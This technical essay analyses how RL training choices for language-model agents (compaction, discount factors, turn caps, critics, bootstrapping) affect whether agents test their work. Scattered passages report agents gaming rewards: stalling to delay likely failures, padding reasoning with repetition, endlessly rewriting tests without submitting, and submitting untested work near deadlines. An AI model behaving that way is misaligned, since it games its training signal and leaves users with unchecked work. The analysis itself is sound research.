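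Compaction goes further and replaces most of the history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. Kim, Shi and colleagues tested it on an agent they had trained without it, comparing windows of about 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens with and without compaction. It helped most in the smallest windows, and with 64,000 tokens the agent did as well as with the full 131,000.

| Window (tokens) | Attempts that needed compaction | Median number of compactions in those attempts |
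|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 87% | 4 |
| 32,768 | 51% | 2 |
| 65,536 | 4% | 1 |

Only 4% of attempts needed compaction in the largest of these windows, so the match with 131,000 tokens mostly reflects how few attempts were that long. The gains in the smaller windows are better evidence that the agent could work from its own summaries.

Song and colleagues summarize blocks of older turns at regular intervals and keep the recent ones word for word. They tested this on two larger models, again without training for it:

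| Model | Largest context reached (tokens) | Average turns | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, full history | 55,400 | 82.0 | 68.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, summaries | 28,500 | 92.9 | 69.8% |
| GLM-4.7, full history | 63,300 | 97.3 | 66.2% |
| GLM-4.7, summaries | 32,500 | 120.0 | 65.8% |

Summaries halved the context that the agents needed and left solve rates about the same, but attempts took 13% more turns with one model and 23% more with the other. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents used the freed context to explore further and correct more mistakes. The agents may also have been looking up things that the summaries left out. In either case, the extra turns could cancel the benefit of the saved context for an agent with a tight turn cap. The method did not measurably help the team's own 32-billion-parameter agent, which the team attributes to the model's smaller size.

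### Training across several windows

A model that trains with a cutoff and receives summaries only after training has had no practice writing them or working from them. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds compaction into reinforcement learning. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the model writes a summary, and the attempt continues in a fresh window with the summary and usually the last two turns. This can happen up to three times, so an attempt can span four windows. The final reward applies to all of them, so a successful submission in the third window also reinforces a test run in the first. It reinforces the summaries too, because the update includes their text.

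They trained two open models from the GLM family and tested them on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | Testing | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One window | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| None | Compaction | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| One window | One window | 58.3% | 52.5% |
| One window | Compaction | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| Compaction, summaries left out of the update | Compaction | 64.5% | 54.5% |
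| Compaction, summaries included | Compaction | 66.4% | 56.0% |

Adding compaction after one-window training helped the larger model but made the smaller one worse, so it does not reliably fix the problems of training with a cutoff. Training with compaction gave the best results for both models. It also beat one-window training with 160,000 tokens, which reached 64.0% on the larger model, though that comparison is somewhat uneven because four windows of 80,000 tokens can hold more total work than one of 160,000.

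The larger model's behaviour bears more directly on thoroughness. When Li and colleagues tested all the versions with compaction, the one trained in a single window made the fewest tool calls. Its reasoning per turn had also become shorter during training, while the fully trained version's became longer. This fits the idea that a cutoff teaches an agent to do less, but the researchers didn't count checks separately. Reasoning also became shorter in the version that trained with compaction but left the summaries out of the update, so removing the cutoff was evidently not enough to prevent the shortening.

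Other developers have taken up the approach. Li and colleagues report that their method is part of the training of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. According to Salle and colleagues, the software company Cursor includes self-summarization in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model. *FoldAct* (2025) lists two research systems, SUPO and FoldAgent, that train summaries and task actions together, and a third, AgentFold, that learns from worked examples how to condense its history.

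Compaction can also shift the pressure from the context window to the time limit. In the terminal-agent training of Yang and colleagues, the attempts closest to their deadline were going through compaction, during which the model generated text more slowly. Since that system cancels the slowest attempts in each batch, an agent could avoid the context cutoff and still receive no score.

### What a summary can lose

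Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much summarizing an agent's history hurt its performance on 200 tasks it had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful attempt at each task partway through and had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the same point, with only as many further actions as the original attempt had used. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across 12 summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best one. Under this limit, any repeated work could cause a failure, so the loss would probably be smaller for an agent with actions to spare.

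The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when it came at three quarters. In web-search tasks, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% over the same change in timing. A coding agent's edits remain in the repository even if the summary omits them, while a search agent's findings exist mostly in its history. Test results are more like search findings, since they disappear with the history unless the agent saves them to a file. If the summary omits a failed test, the broken code remains with no record that it is broken. The agent can rerun the test, but only if it suspects a problem, and doing so uses another turn and adds another log to the context.

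A summary can also present a guess as fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in earlier tool output and three contradicted it. Similarly, a summary could record a fix as tested when the agent had only planned to test it. Chen and colleagues found that agents tended to stop early when a summary presented tentative evidence as settled. In a browsing example from *Slipstream* (2026), the agent had three candidate answers and had only partly verified one. The summary dropped the correct candidate, and the agent never recovered it.

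Instructions to check, such as "Run the full test suite before submitting," may be especially easy to lose when an agent's context is summarized, because they describe how to work rather than what to build. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, and the first summary left out about one of the three on average. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

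Some developers guard against these losses. Kim, Shi and colleagues explicitly ask for the tests run and their results in their summary prompt. Google's Gemini CLI uses an extra turn to have the model check its summary for missing information. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found no other agent that checks its own summaries. When Salle and colleagues kept a full copy of the history on disk, no model did better than with an ordinary summary, and one did worse.

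Letting an agent continue from a summary instead of cutting it off reduces how much a check must raise the success rate to be worthwhile, even if the summary is poor. In the earlier example, reading a full log had to add 9.2 points because any attempt that overflowed the window earned nothing. If such an attempt instead continues from a summary and keeps 86% of its chance of success, roughly the late-stage coding result in *CompAct-Bench*, reading the log has to add only about 1.0 point. It has to add 2.8 points if the attempt keeps 64% of its chance, as in early-stage coding, and 5.5 points if it keeps 35%, as in late-stage search. These figures assume one summary per attempt and enough turns and time left to continue.

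## Discount factors: how delay alone lowers the value of a careful attempt

Turn caps and context cutoffs don't reduce an agent's reward until it gets close to them. A discount factor below 1 lowers the value of the eventual reward with every turn, starting with the first, however many turns and tokens remain. This has the same effect on expected reward as a cutoff at a random moment. If the software had a 5% chance of stopping an attempt after each turn and gave no reward for unfinished work, the agent's average reward would be the same as under a discount factor of 0.95.

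Tasks that never end need discounting, because without it the sum of future rewards could grow without limit. An agent's attempt always ends, so developers can leave discounting out. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training design choices, reports that nearly all frameworks for language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1, which means no discounting. The evidence on how delay affects an agent's behaviour therefore comes from a few runs that set γ lower.

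### What a check has to add

The discounted return from turn t is the sum of all rewards from that turn onward, each shrunk by its delay. If r_k is the reward at turn k and T is the last turn,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

If the only reward is an outcome reward R at the final turn T, the discounted sum at turn t is R multiplied by γ once for each turn between t and T. At γ = 0.95, a success with R = 1 is worth 0.95 when it is one turn away and about 0.13 when it is forty turns away.

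Suppose the coding agent has written its fix and could submit on the next turn. As before, p is the chance that the fix is right, and a check of c turns raises that chance by Δ. Submitting immediately earns p on average. Checking delays the reward by c turns, so it pays only if

$$(p+\Delta)\,\gamma^{c} > p \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\Delta}{p} > \gamma^{-c} - 1$$

With p = 0.60, the check must add at least this many percentage points:

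| Discount factor | One-turn check | Six-turn check | Twelve-turn check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.98 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 21.6 | never pays |
| 0.90 | 6.7 | never pays | never pays |

"Never pays" means that even a perfect check, which would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points, is not worth the delay. The agent's six-turn test run raises it by 12 points. Without the tests, the average return is 0.600. Running them raises it to 0.678 at γ = 0.99 but lowers it to 0.529 at γ = 0.95, so an agent that learns from this return alone should keep the tests at 0.99 and drop them at 0.95. The two choices give equal returns at a γ of about 0.970.

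If the tests find a mistake and repairing it takes four more turns, the threshold at γ = 0.95 rises from 21.6 to 26.5 points.

The condition doesn't depend on how many turns the agent has already used. An agent that finishes early under a turn cap can test its work without penalty, but under discounting every extra turn reduces the value of success. The agent can still save its checks for work it doubts, because the condition depends on Δ relative to p. At γ = 0.95, a six-turn check that adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a correct fix raises the expected return whenever that chance was below about 33% before the check.

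The effects of a cap and a discount also add up. On the ordinary tasks in the turn-cap example, testing earned 0.612 and skipping earned 0.570. At γ = 0.99, the delay lowers the figure for testing to about 0.576, which removes most of its advantage. This slightly overstates the loss, because the cap cuts off the longest attempts, and discounting has already shrunk their reward the most.

### Discounting by token

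Some training methods treat each token as a separate action and apply γ once per token, so even a γ very close to 1 can discount heavily. At 500 tokens a turn, a per-token γ of 0.9999 multiplies the reward by 0.951 each turn, almost the same as a per-turn γ of 0.95. At that rate, the six-turn test run would have to add 21.0 points.

The effect of a discount also depends on which tokens it covers. If it covers tool output, an 8,000-token test log multiplies the reward by 0.45, so reading the log is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the success rate. A filtered log of 400 tokens has to add only 2.4 percentage points. If the discount covers only what the model writes, neither log lowers the reward. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source collection of training environments, notes that successful training with each token as an action tends to use a γ of 1.

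A steep per-token discount concentrates the reward on the last stretch of text. At γ = 0.99, a token written 500 tokens before the end gets less than 1% of the final reward. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. A low factor worked well for the repetition penalty because it directed the penalty at the repeated words. But when they lowered the factor for correct answers, the model scored worse and quickly gave up on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. They attribute this to training undervaluing the intermediate steps, since only the tokens just before the answer earned much reward.

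The model also wrote "alternatively," more often, which the team took as a sign that it was trying another approach. Simply counting such words could have made the model seem more careful, when it was actually less patient.

### When failure earns a negative reward

The break-even condition assumes that a failed attempt earns 0. Some developers give failure a negative reward instead, and discounting then makes a late failure better than an early one. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A fix with a 30% chance of being right has an expected return of −0.40 if the agent submits it immediately. If the agent wastes six turns first, the expected return rises to −0.29 at γ = 0.95.

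With these rewards, the condition for a useful check becomes

$$\Delta > \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(\gamma^{-c}-1\right)$$

Changing the rewards for failure and success from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 would not affect the agent's best choice without discounting. With discounting, it can reverse the pressure against checking. At γ = 0.95 and a 0.60 chance of success without the check (p), a six-turn check has to add only 3.6 percentage points to be worthwhile under the new rewards, compared with 21.6 under the old ones. When p is below 0.5, the expected reward is negative and delay shrinks the expected penalty, so the agent benefits from stalling as much as from the delay caused by checking.

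Yeo and colleagues built a similar incentive into one of their reward formulas, which penalized short wrong answers more than long wrong ones to encourage the model to keep reasoning when it was unlikely to be right. After enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, and the team needed a separate penalty on repeated phrases to contain this. The incentive came from the formula rather than a discount factor, but both make it advantageous to delay a likely failure.

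### The length tax

ProCredit, a method from Ma and colleagues, reruns the grader's tests after every turn of a training attempt and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of tests that pass. A turn that only looks something up, or tests work without changing it, gets no immediate reward. Ma and colleagues prove a proposition about the size of the length tax when such a turn is added to an otherwise unchanged attempt.

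Choose a turn m and insert the extra turn right after it. For any turn t up to m, split the return into E, the discounted value of the rewards from t to m, and D, the discounted value of the rewards after m. Before the insertion,

$$G_t = E + D$$

The insertion delays every reward in D by one turn, so each picks up one more factor of γ:

$$G_t' = E + \gamma D$$

The return therefore falls by (1 − γ)D. At γ = 0.95, each added turn reduces the value of later rewards by 5%, measured from any earlier turn, and at γ = 1 there is no reduction.

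The proposition gives only the value an attempt loses when a check delays its rewards, because it holds the rest of the attempt fixed. A test run that leads to a repair also changes the later rewards, and the break-even condition shows whether the gain makes up for the loss from delay.

Two successful attempts can get different credit when γ = 0.95 and the only reward is for the outcome. One agent finishes its fix on turn 40 and submits on turn 41. Another does the same work, tests for six turns and submits on turn 47. The first attempt's credit averages 0.43 per turn, and the second's averages 0.39. The test turns get more than either average because they come near the end. But on turn 41, submitting gets a credit of 1, while starting the tests gets 0.735. Training can therefore reinforce both actions but reinforce submitting more, making the agent more likely to submit.

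### Discounting on AppWorld

Ma and colleagues tested discounting on AppWorld with models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, training each version three times. They discounted only the part of the method that compares individual turns. The part that compares whole attempts stayed undiscounted, so the experiment probably understates what full discounting would do. They also varied γ in GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns taken in the same state and whose default γ is 0.95. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed:

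| Model | GRPO (no discount) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9B | 72.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35B | 75.0 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved ProCredit by about 3, 10 and 13 points. The 3-point gain is little more than the variation between runs, but the larger gains are harder to attribute to chance. GiGPO showed the same pattern on the two larger models. With discounting, both methods did worse on those models than plain GRPO, which lacks their finer-grained rewards.

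In training groups where every attempt succeeds, discounting creates a signal that plain GRPO lacks, based almost entirely on length. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 94.1%, 94.2% and 91.9% of these groups, from the smallest model to the largest. When the team recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the shares fell to 5.0%, 6.3% and 15.5%.

But these groups account for less than half of the drop in completion. Discounting only them lowered completion by 4.5 points at 9B and 4.3 at 35B, and made no clear difference at 4B. The rest of the drop came from discounting groups that included failures. One likely reason is that the early turns of a long success earn so little discounted credit that they fall below the group's average, so training discourages them even though the attempt succeeded.

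Ma and colleagues also sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO solved them:

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
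| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Attempts became shorter at every level of difficulty. The team thinks easy tasks leave little to cut, while on harder ones discounting removed steps the task required. That explanation fits the 4B model well, but the 9B model lost nearly 7 points even on easy tasks.

The drop in success on hard tasks is larger than the discount would justify. At γ = 0.95, saving seven turns makes a success worth about 1.44 times as much, so shorter attempts increase the discounted reward as long as the success rate falls by less than about 31% in relative terms. On hard tasks, the 9B model's success rate fell by half. By this rough estimate, its discounted reward was about a quarter lower than the undiscounted model's would have been on hard tasks, roughly the same on medium tasks and about 5% higher on easy ones. Perhaps the model learned to be brief on tasks where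 that increased its reward, and this also made it brief on tasks where it didn't. The estimate is not conclusive because it uses average lengths that include failed attempts.

The study counted turns rather than checks, so the missing turns could have been tests, lookups or part of the work. It shows that discounting shortened attempts and led to fewer successes, but only suggests that agents checked less.

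### When shorter attempts lose nothing

The case for discounting is strongest when extra turns are wasted. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number was higher or lower. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that counts up from 1 eventually finds the number and earns the same reward as one that halves the range each time. With lower values of γ, the model took fewer turns and approached the efficient solution, binary search, which they say takes about 5.6 turns.

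In this game, a wasted guess doesn't change whether the agent eventually finds the number. Its Δ in the break-even condition is zero, so any discount factor below 1 correctly discourages it. Testing a bug fix is different because the extra turns can change the outcome.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, found that discounting could also shorten mathematical reasoning without hurting accuracy. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, then trained with GRPO. Two of their models gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

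| Test and model | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Accuracy held up partly because of how they chose γ. They reported the run with the shortest answers among the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists, but not that a value picked in advance would preserve accuracy. When they swept γ for another model on GSM8K, smaller values reliably shortened the answers but could also lower accuracy.

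When the discount covered the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about half a point to one point. Some of the errors look like carelessness, since the model sometimes left out formatting the grader needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. The team also warns that if a model changes too fast under discounting, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they added a penalty to keep each update small.

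Their theory explains when discounting is safe. Let p be the chance of success, L the average length of successful attempts, and ε = 1 − γ. The expected discounted reward is approximately

$$p\,\bigl(1-\varepsilon\,(L-1)\bigr)$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to ε². When γ is close enough to 1, the success rate dominates, and length only decides between strategies that succeed equally often. If the agent has a finite set of strategies to choose from, some threshold below 1 always exists above which discounting sacrifices no success.

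The smaller a check's benefit, the higher γ must be to preserve it. In the running example, a γ of 0.98 preserves a six-turn check that adds 12 points, but a six-turn check that adds one point needs a γ above about 0.997. To preserve the checks across a whole set of tasks, γ has to exceed the highest of their thresholds, which will come from the long checks with small benefits. A developer who tunes γ by watching average accuracy could easily miss the loss of such a check, since one point is within the noise of many evaluations.

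### When extra turns earn their own reward

In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) found that a γ of 1 made agents explore too much. Their agents can try an action, see what it does, go back and write down what they learned. A separate model estimates how useful the notes are for completing the task, and the agent earns a reward for useful ones. Trying an action and going back takes two steps, so the reward formula multiplies the estimated value of newly gathered information by γ².

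They swept γ from 0.5 to 1. The table shows the average number of steps for part of that range:

| Environment | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 12.4 | 17.3 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.1 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 38.7 |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 13.2 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 44.8 |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 11.8 | 18.3 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

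Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 1 roughly doubled the length of attempts in all four environments. Near 1, the agents gathered redundant information that interfered with their decisions. At low values, discounting removed most of the reward for exploring, and training became much like ordinary GRPO. The team chose 0.9.

This is consistent with the AppWorld result. ProCredit gives no reward for a turn that leaves the task's state unchanged, so discounting penalizes such turns. Hua and colleagues' agents earn a reward for exploring, which the formula does not limit at γ = 1. Because γ also sets the size of that reward, the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of delay. Exploring before acting also differs from testing finished work, though both use turns to reduce uncertainty.

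Discounting also gives an exploratory action a lower return than the final action that follows it, only because it comes earlier. If training compares the two, exploration looks like the worse choice. Hua and colleagues therefore compare actions only when the agents are in the same state and have visited it equally often. Without this rule, exploration and success rates both rose at first and then collapsed. The same rule might prevent an unfair comparison between a test run and the submission that follows, but they didn't try this.

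A discount can also apply between attempts instead of between turns. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a method called LaMer to give an agent up to three tries at the same task, with written reflection between them. When a later try succeeds, the earlier ones also earn credit, reduced by a between-attempt discount factor for each try of delay. A low factor pushes the agent to solve the task on the first try, while a high one makes it worth using that try to learn.

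The best discount factor was about 0.6 for WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and about 0.9 for Minesweeper, where exploring helps more. On Minesweeper, LaMer's default version, which used 0.6, succeeded less often on the first try than the best agent trained on single attempts (44.1% vs. 52.0%), but more often within three tries (74.4% vs. 55.1%).

This kind of discount can make checks more attractive. Suppose the coding agent gets two tries, each with a 60% chance of success without tests and 72% with them, and there is no discount within a try. With no discount between tries either, testing raises the expected reward by 8.2 points. If a success on the second try counts for only 0.6, testing raises it by 9.7 points, because a success on the first try is now worth more than one on the second.

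### Why standard GRPO does not discount

Standard GRPO does not discount rewards within an attempt. Liu and colleagues explain that it treats the whole interaction as one action with one reward, so there is no delay to discount. This fixes γ at 1, and teams that want quick agents tune the turn cap instead. Liu and colleagues consider this a weakness because it removes the incentive to solve problems quickly, but it also removes one of the pressures against long checks.

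Developers can still apply discounting by reducing each attempt's reward according to its length before comparing the group, as Ayoub and colleagues do. Standard GRPO then divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, so even a mild discount has a strong effect. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, four in 41 turns and four in 47 because they ran tests. The discounted rewards differ noticeably at γ = 0.95 and by less than 1% at γ = 0.999. In both cases, the division gives the short attempts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1.

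A discount that in theory only breaks ties can thus produce full-sized updates on every task the agent always solves, where its checks are least likely to matter. Whether the pressure to skip checks spreads to harder tasks depends on how well the agent distinguishes them from the ones it always solves, and the AppWorld results for the 9B model suggest that it may not do so reliably. In ProCredit, the pressure does weaken as γ approaches 1, because the method doesn't divide its comparison of turns by a standard deviation.

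### Credit decay without a discount

Training methods that use a critic have another parameter, λ, that can weaken the credit for early turns even when γ is 1. It belongs to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a common way of working out how much each action helped. The critic predicts the future reward at every turn. With V_t for its prediction before turn t, the surprise at that turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

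and the advantage adds up the surprises from that turn onward, giving later ones less weight:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

When γ is 1, a success is worth the same however late it comes. If λ is also 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, and the advantage at turn t is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that turn. If λ is 0.95 instead, a prediction error 20 turns later counts for only 36% as much as one at turn t.

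Whether this reduces the credit for a check depends on how soon the critic updates its prediction. Suppose it predicts a 60% chance of success, and the agent then runs tests that raise the true chance to 72%. If the critic immediately raises its prediction to 72%, the check gets the full credit of 0.12 at any value of λ. If its prediction stays at 60% until the grade arrives 20 turns later, the check gets 0.12 on average with λ = 1 but only 0.043 with λ = 0.95, which still favours checking.

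A mistaken critic can make the credit for a useful check negative. Long attempts fail more often, so a critic might learn to treat repeated testing as a sign of trouble. Suppose its predicted chance of success drops from 60% to 50% when the tests begin. That immediately takes 0.10 off the check's credit. The final outcome now exceeds the prediction by 0.22 on average, but with λ = 0.95 only 0.079 of that is credited to the check, so the total is −0.021. Training would then discourage a check that makes success more likely. With λ = 1, the credit would still be +0.12.

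Lowering γ changes the goal by making a late success worth less than an early one, so the agent would learn to skip some useful checks even with a perfect critic. Lowering λ changes only how training estimates each action's contribution, and with a perfect critic it would not change the expected advantages.

Real critics fall well short of that. Liu and colleagues found that the method with a critic did best on a long Sudoku task but poorly on Minesweeper, and they attribute the Minesweeper result to the difficulty of training an accurate critic. So far, the size of λ's effect on checking in trained agents is an inference from the formula. Yeo and colleagues set λ to 1 and found that this worked, though they did little tuning. With that setting, a test the agent runs early in an attempt gets the same share of the final surprise as one it runs just before submission, but the early test's credit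 is noisier because it includes the effects of everything the agent did afterwards.

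## Estimating what lies beyond the limit, and telling the agent how much time is left

A critic can predict what an unfinished attempt would have earned, so training with one doesn't have to score every cut-off attempt as a failure. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues worked out when to use such a prediction. If the task really has a deadline, the agent should see how much time remains. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the learner should instead bootstrap, which means adding an estimate of future reward wherever the limit stops an attempt.

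### The two update rules

After each turn, the critic moves its prediction toward a target y. Let r be the reward on that turn, V the critic's prediction, s′ the next state and h the number of turns left. For a real deadline, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the attempt ends, including at the limit} \\ r + \gamma V(s', h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a limit that exists only in training, it is

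$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the limit} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the cap stops the coding agent while it is testing a fix, and the critic gives the unfinished attempt a 0.7 chance of success. With no discounting, the target is 0 under the first rule and 0.7 under the second. If the critic predicted 0.65 one turn earlier, the last turn looks like a loss of 0.65 under the first rule and a gain of 0.05 under the second.

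The second rule is easy to get wrong in code. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library for these calculations, points out that the value stored after a truncated turn belongs to the next attempt, so the training program has to supply the correct value separately. The advantage calculation in PufferLib, another reinforcement learning library, uses a single "done" flag for both kinds of ending and has no way to add an estimate.

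### How the wrong rule misprices a check

Suppose the cap exists only for convenience in training, but the learning algorithm scores cut-off attempts as zero, and the critic's input doesn't include the turn number. Submitting the fix immediately succeeds 60% of the time, and testing it first raises this to 72% if the attempt isn't cut off. If the cap cuts off 30% of the attempts that include testing, the critic learns a value of 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504 for an agent that has started testing. This is lower than the 0.6 for submitting immediately, so testing looks worse, as it will whenever the cap cuts off more than a sixth of those attempts.

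Because the critic doesn't receive the turn number, it treats turn 20 like turn 55 and also undervalues testing when the agent has plenty of turns left. If it did receive the turn number, it would assign low values only to test runs near the cap. With bootstrapping and an accurate critic, testing is worth 0.72 whichever turn it starts on.

The opposite mistake is to value outcomes that the agent has no time to reach. Pardo and colleagues show this in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the game ends after three turns. A standard learner sees its position but not the time, so it gives a square two moves from the larger reward the same value, about 31 by their formula, however many turns remain. The correct value is about 47.5 with two or three turns left, and 0 with one, when the agent should stay where it is.

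The standard agent always headed for the nearest reward, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that was told how much time was left stayed put in those cases. A third agent, trained with bootstrapping at the limit, headed for the larger reward from anywhere, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. A coding agent that made the standard agent's mistake might start a six-turn test run with three turns left.

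### Results in games and simulated robots

In another of their games, a driver stuck in a queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Each turn, staying in the queue gives a 50% chance of moving forward, while overtaking gives an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the game. With no deadline, a driver who always overtakes reaches the exit about 35% of the time, while one who never overtakes always gets there eventually. The agent that saw the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents without that information settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

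Pardo and colleagues also compared agents that were told the remaining time with agents that weren't, on 19 simulated control tasks with ten training runs for each. Telling agents the time improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. The difference was largest when rewards weren't discounted, because training without the time often failed badly there. One simulated robot, rewarded for distance, learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This is the best policy for a fixed period, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. In the same way, a coding agent could learn to submit untested work whenever the displayed count gets low, although its real users might allow it more time.

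Bootstrapping did better when the aim was to keep going. With it, a hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another task, agents trained in 50-step episodes to push a cube to one target after another. In a 1,000-step test, the bootstrapped agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) confirmed the benefit in *Learning to Locomote* with a different learning algorithm, again over ten runs. The gains were clearest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that reached the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others. Bootstrapping corrects little when a robot usually falls over before reaching the limit.

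### When nothing teaches the agent to finish

These robots earn reward as they move, while a coding agent earns it only by submitting a correct fix. If the critic assigns a value of 0.7 to every unfinished attempt, an agent whose fix has a 60% chance of being right does better by stalling until the cap than by submitting. Some of Song and colleagues' agents kept rewriting their tests and never submitted, and a critic that overvalued unfinished attempts would have rewarded them for it.

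More data might not correct the critic if the agent always stalls and so never sees a final grade. With no reward along the way and γ = 1, the target for each state is the prediction for the next one. A critic that predicts 0.7 everywhere fits these targets perfectly, even though an agent that never submits earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, each target would be 1% lower than the prediction, and repeated updates would bring the value down to zero. Discounting gives a bootstrapped agent a reason to finish, but most language model training doesn't use it.

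*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model with a critic that also scored unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 50% of the responses were unfinished both at the start of training and over the last hundred steps. Average length barely changed, from 3,313 tokens to 3,462. The model evidently learned neither to finish more often nor to stall. It was also writing single responses rather than working as an agent.

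### Critics for language-model agents

Group-based training has no estimate of the reward a cut-off attempt would have gone on to earn. The group's average reward reflects how often the model solves the task from the start, not how promising a particular unfinished attempt is. If the training algorithm gave a cut-off attempt the average reward of the others in its group, the attempt's advantage would be zero, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage its turns.

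Using a separate prediction to credit the cut-off attempt in the earlier group of eight with 0.7 instead of 0 would change its advantage from −0.375 to about +0.24. Training would then reinforce the test run that the cap interrupted.

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a critic to make one prediction per turn instead of one per token. They argue that per-token predictions are harder to learn because the text grows one token at a time while the model writes, then by a whole block when a tool replies. The method scored higher than a per-token critic in all five comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, the average reward was 2.29 with per-turn predictions and 1.93 with per-token ones, while GRPO training collapsed.

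A critic alone doesn't solve the cutoff problem. Li and colleagues' formula calculates the last turn's advantage as the final reward minus the critic's prediction, with no separate case for a cut-off attempt. Developers would still have to add the second update rule. Small changes to the learning rate of Li and colleagues' critic could also make training fail.

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps. When a crash or another outside failure cut an attempt short, the model learned faster and reached a higher final success rate if future reward was counted as zero than if it was estimated by the critic. They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable prediction.

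This is evidence against bootstrapping from a poor critic, but it isn't a direct test of turn caps. Beechey and colleagues treated running out of steps as a normal ending, so the comparison covered only outside failures such as crashes. They also chose eight tasks that the model rarely solved at first, which made zero a fairly accurate guess early in training. A crash can also interrupt any attempt, while a cap stops only long ones.

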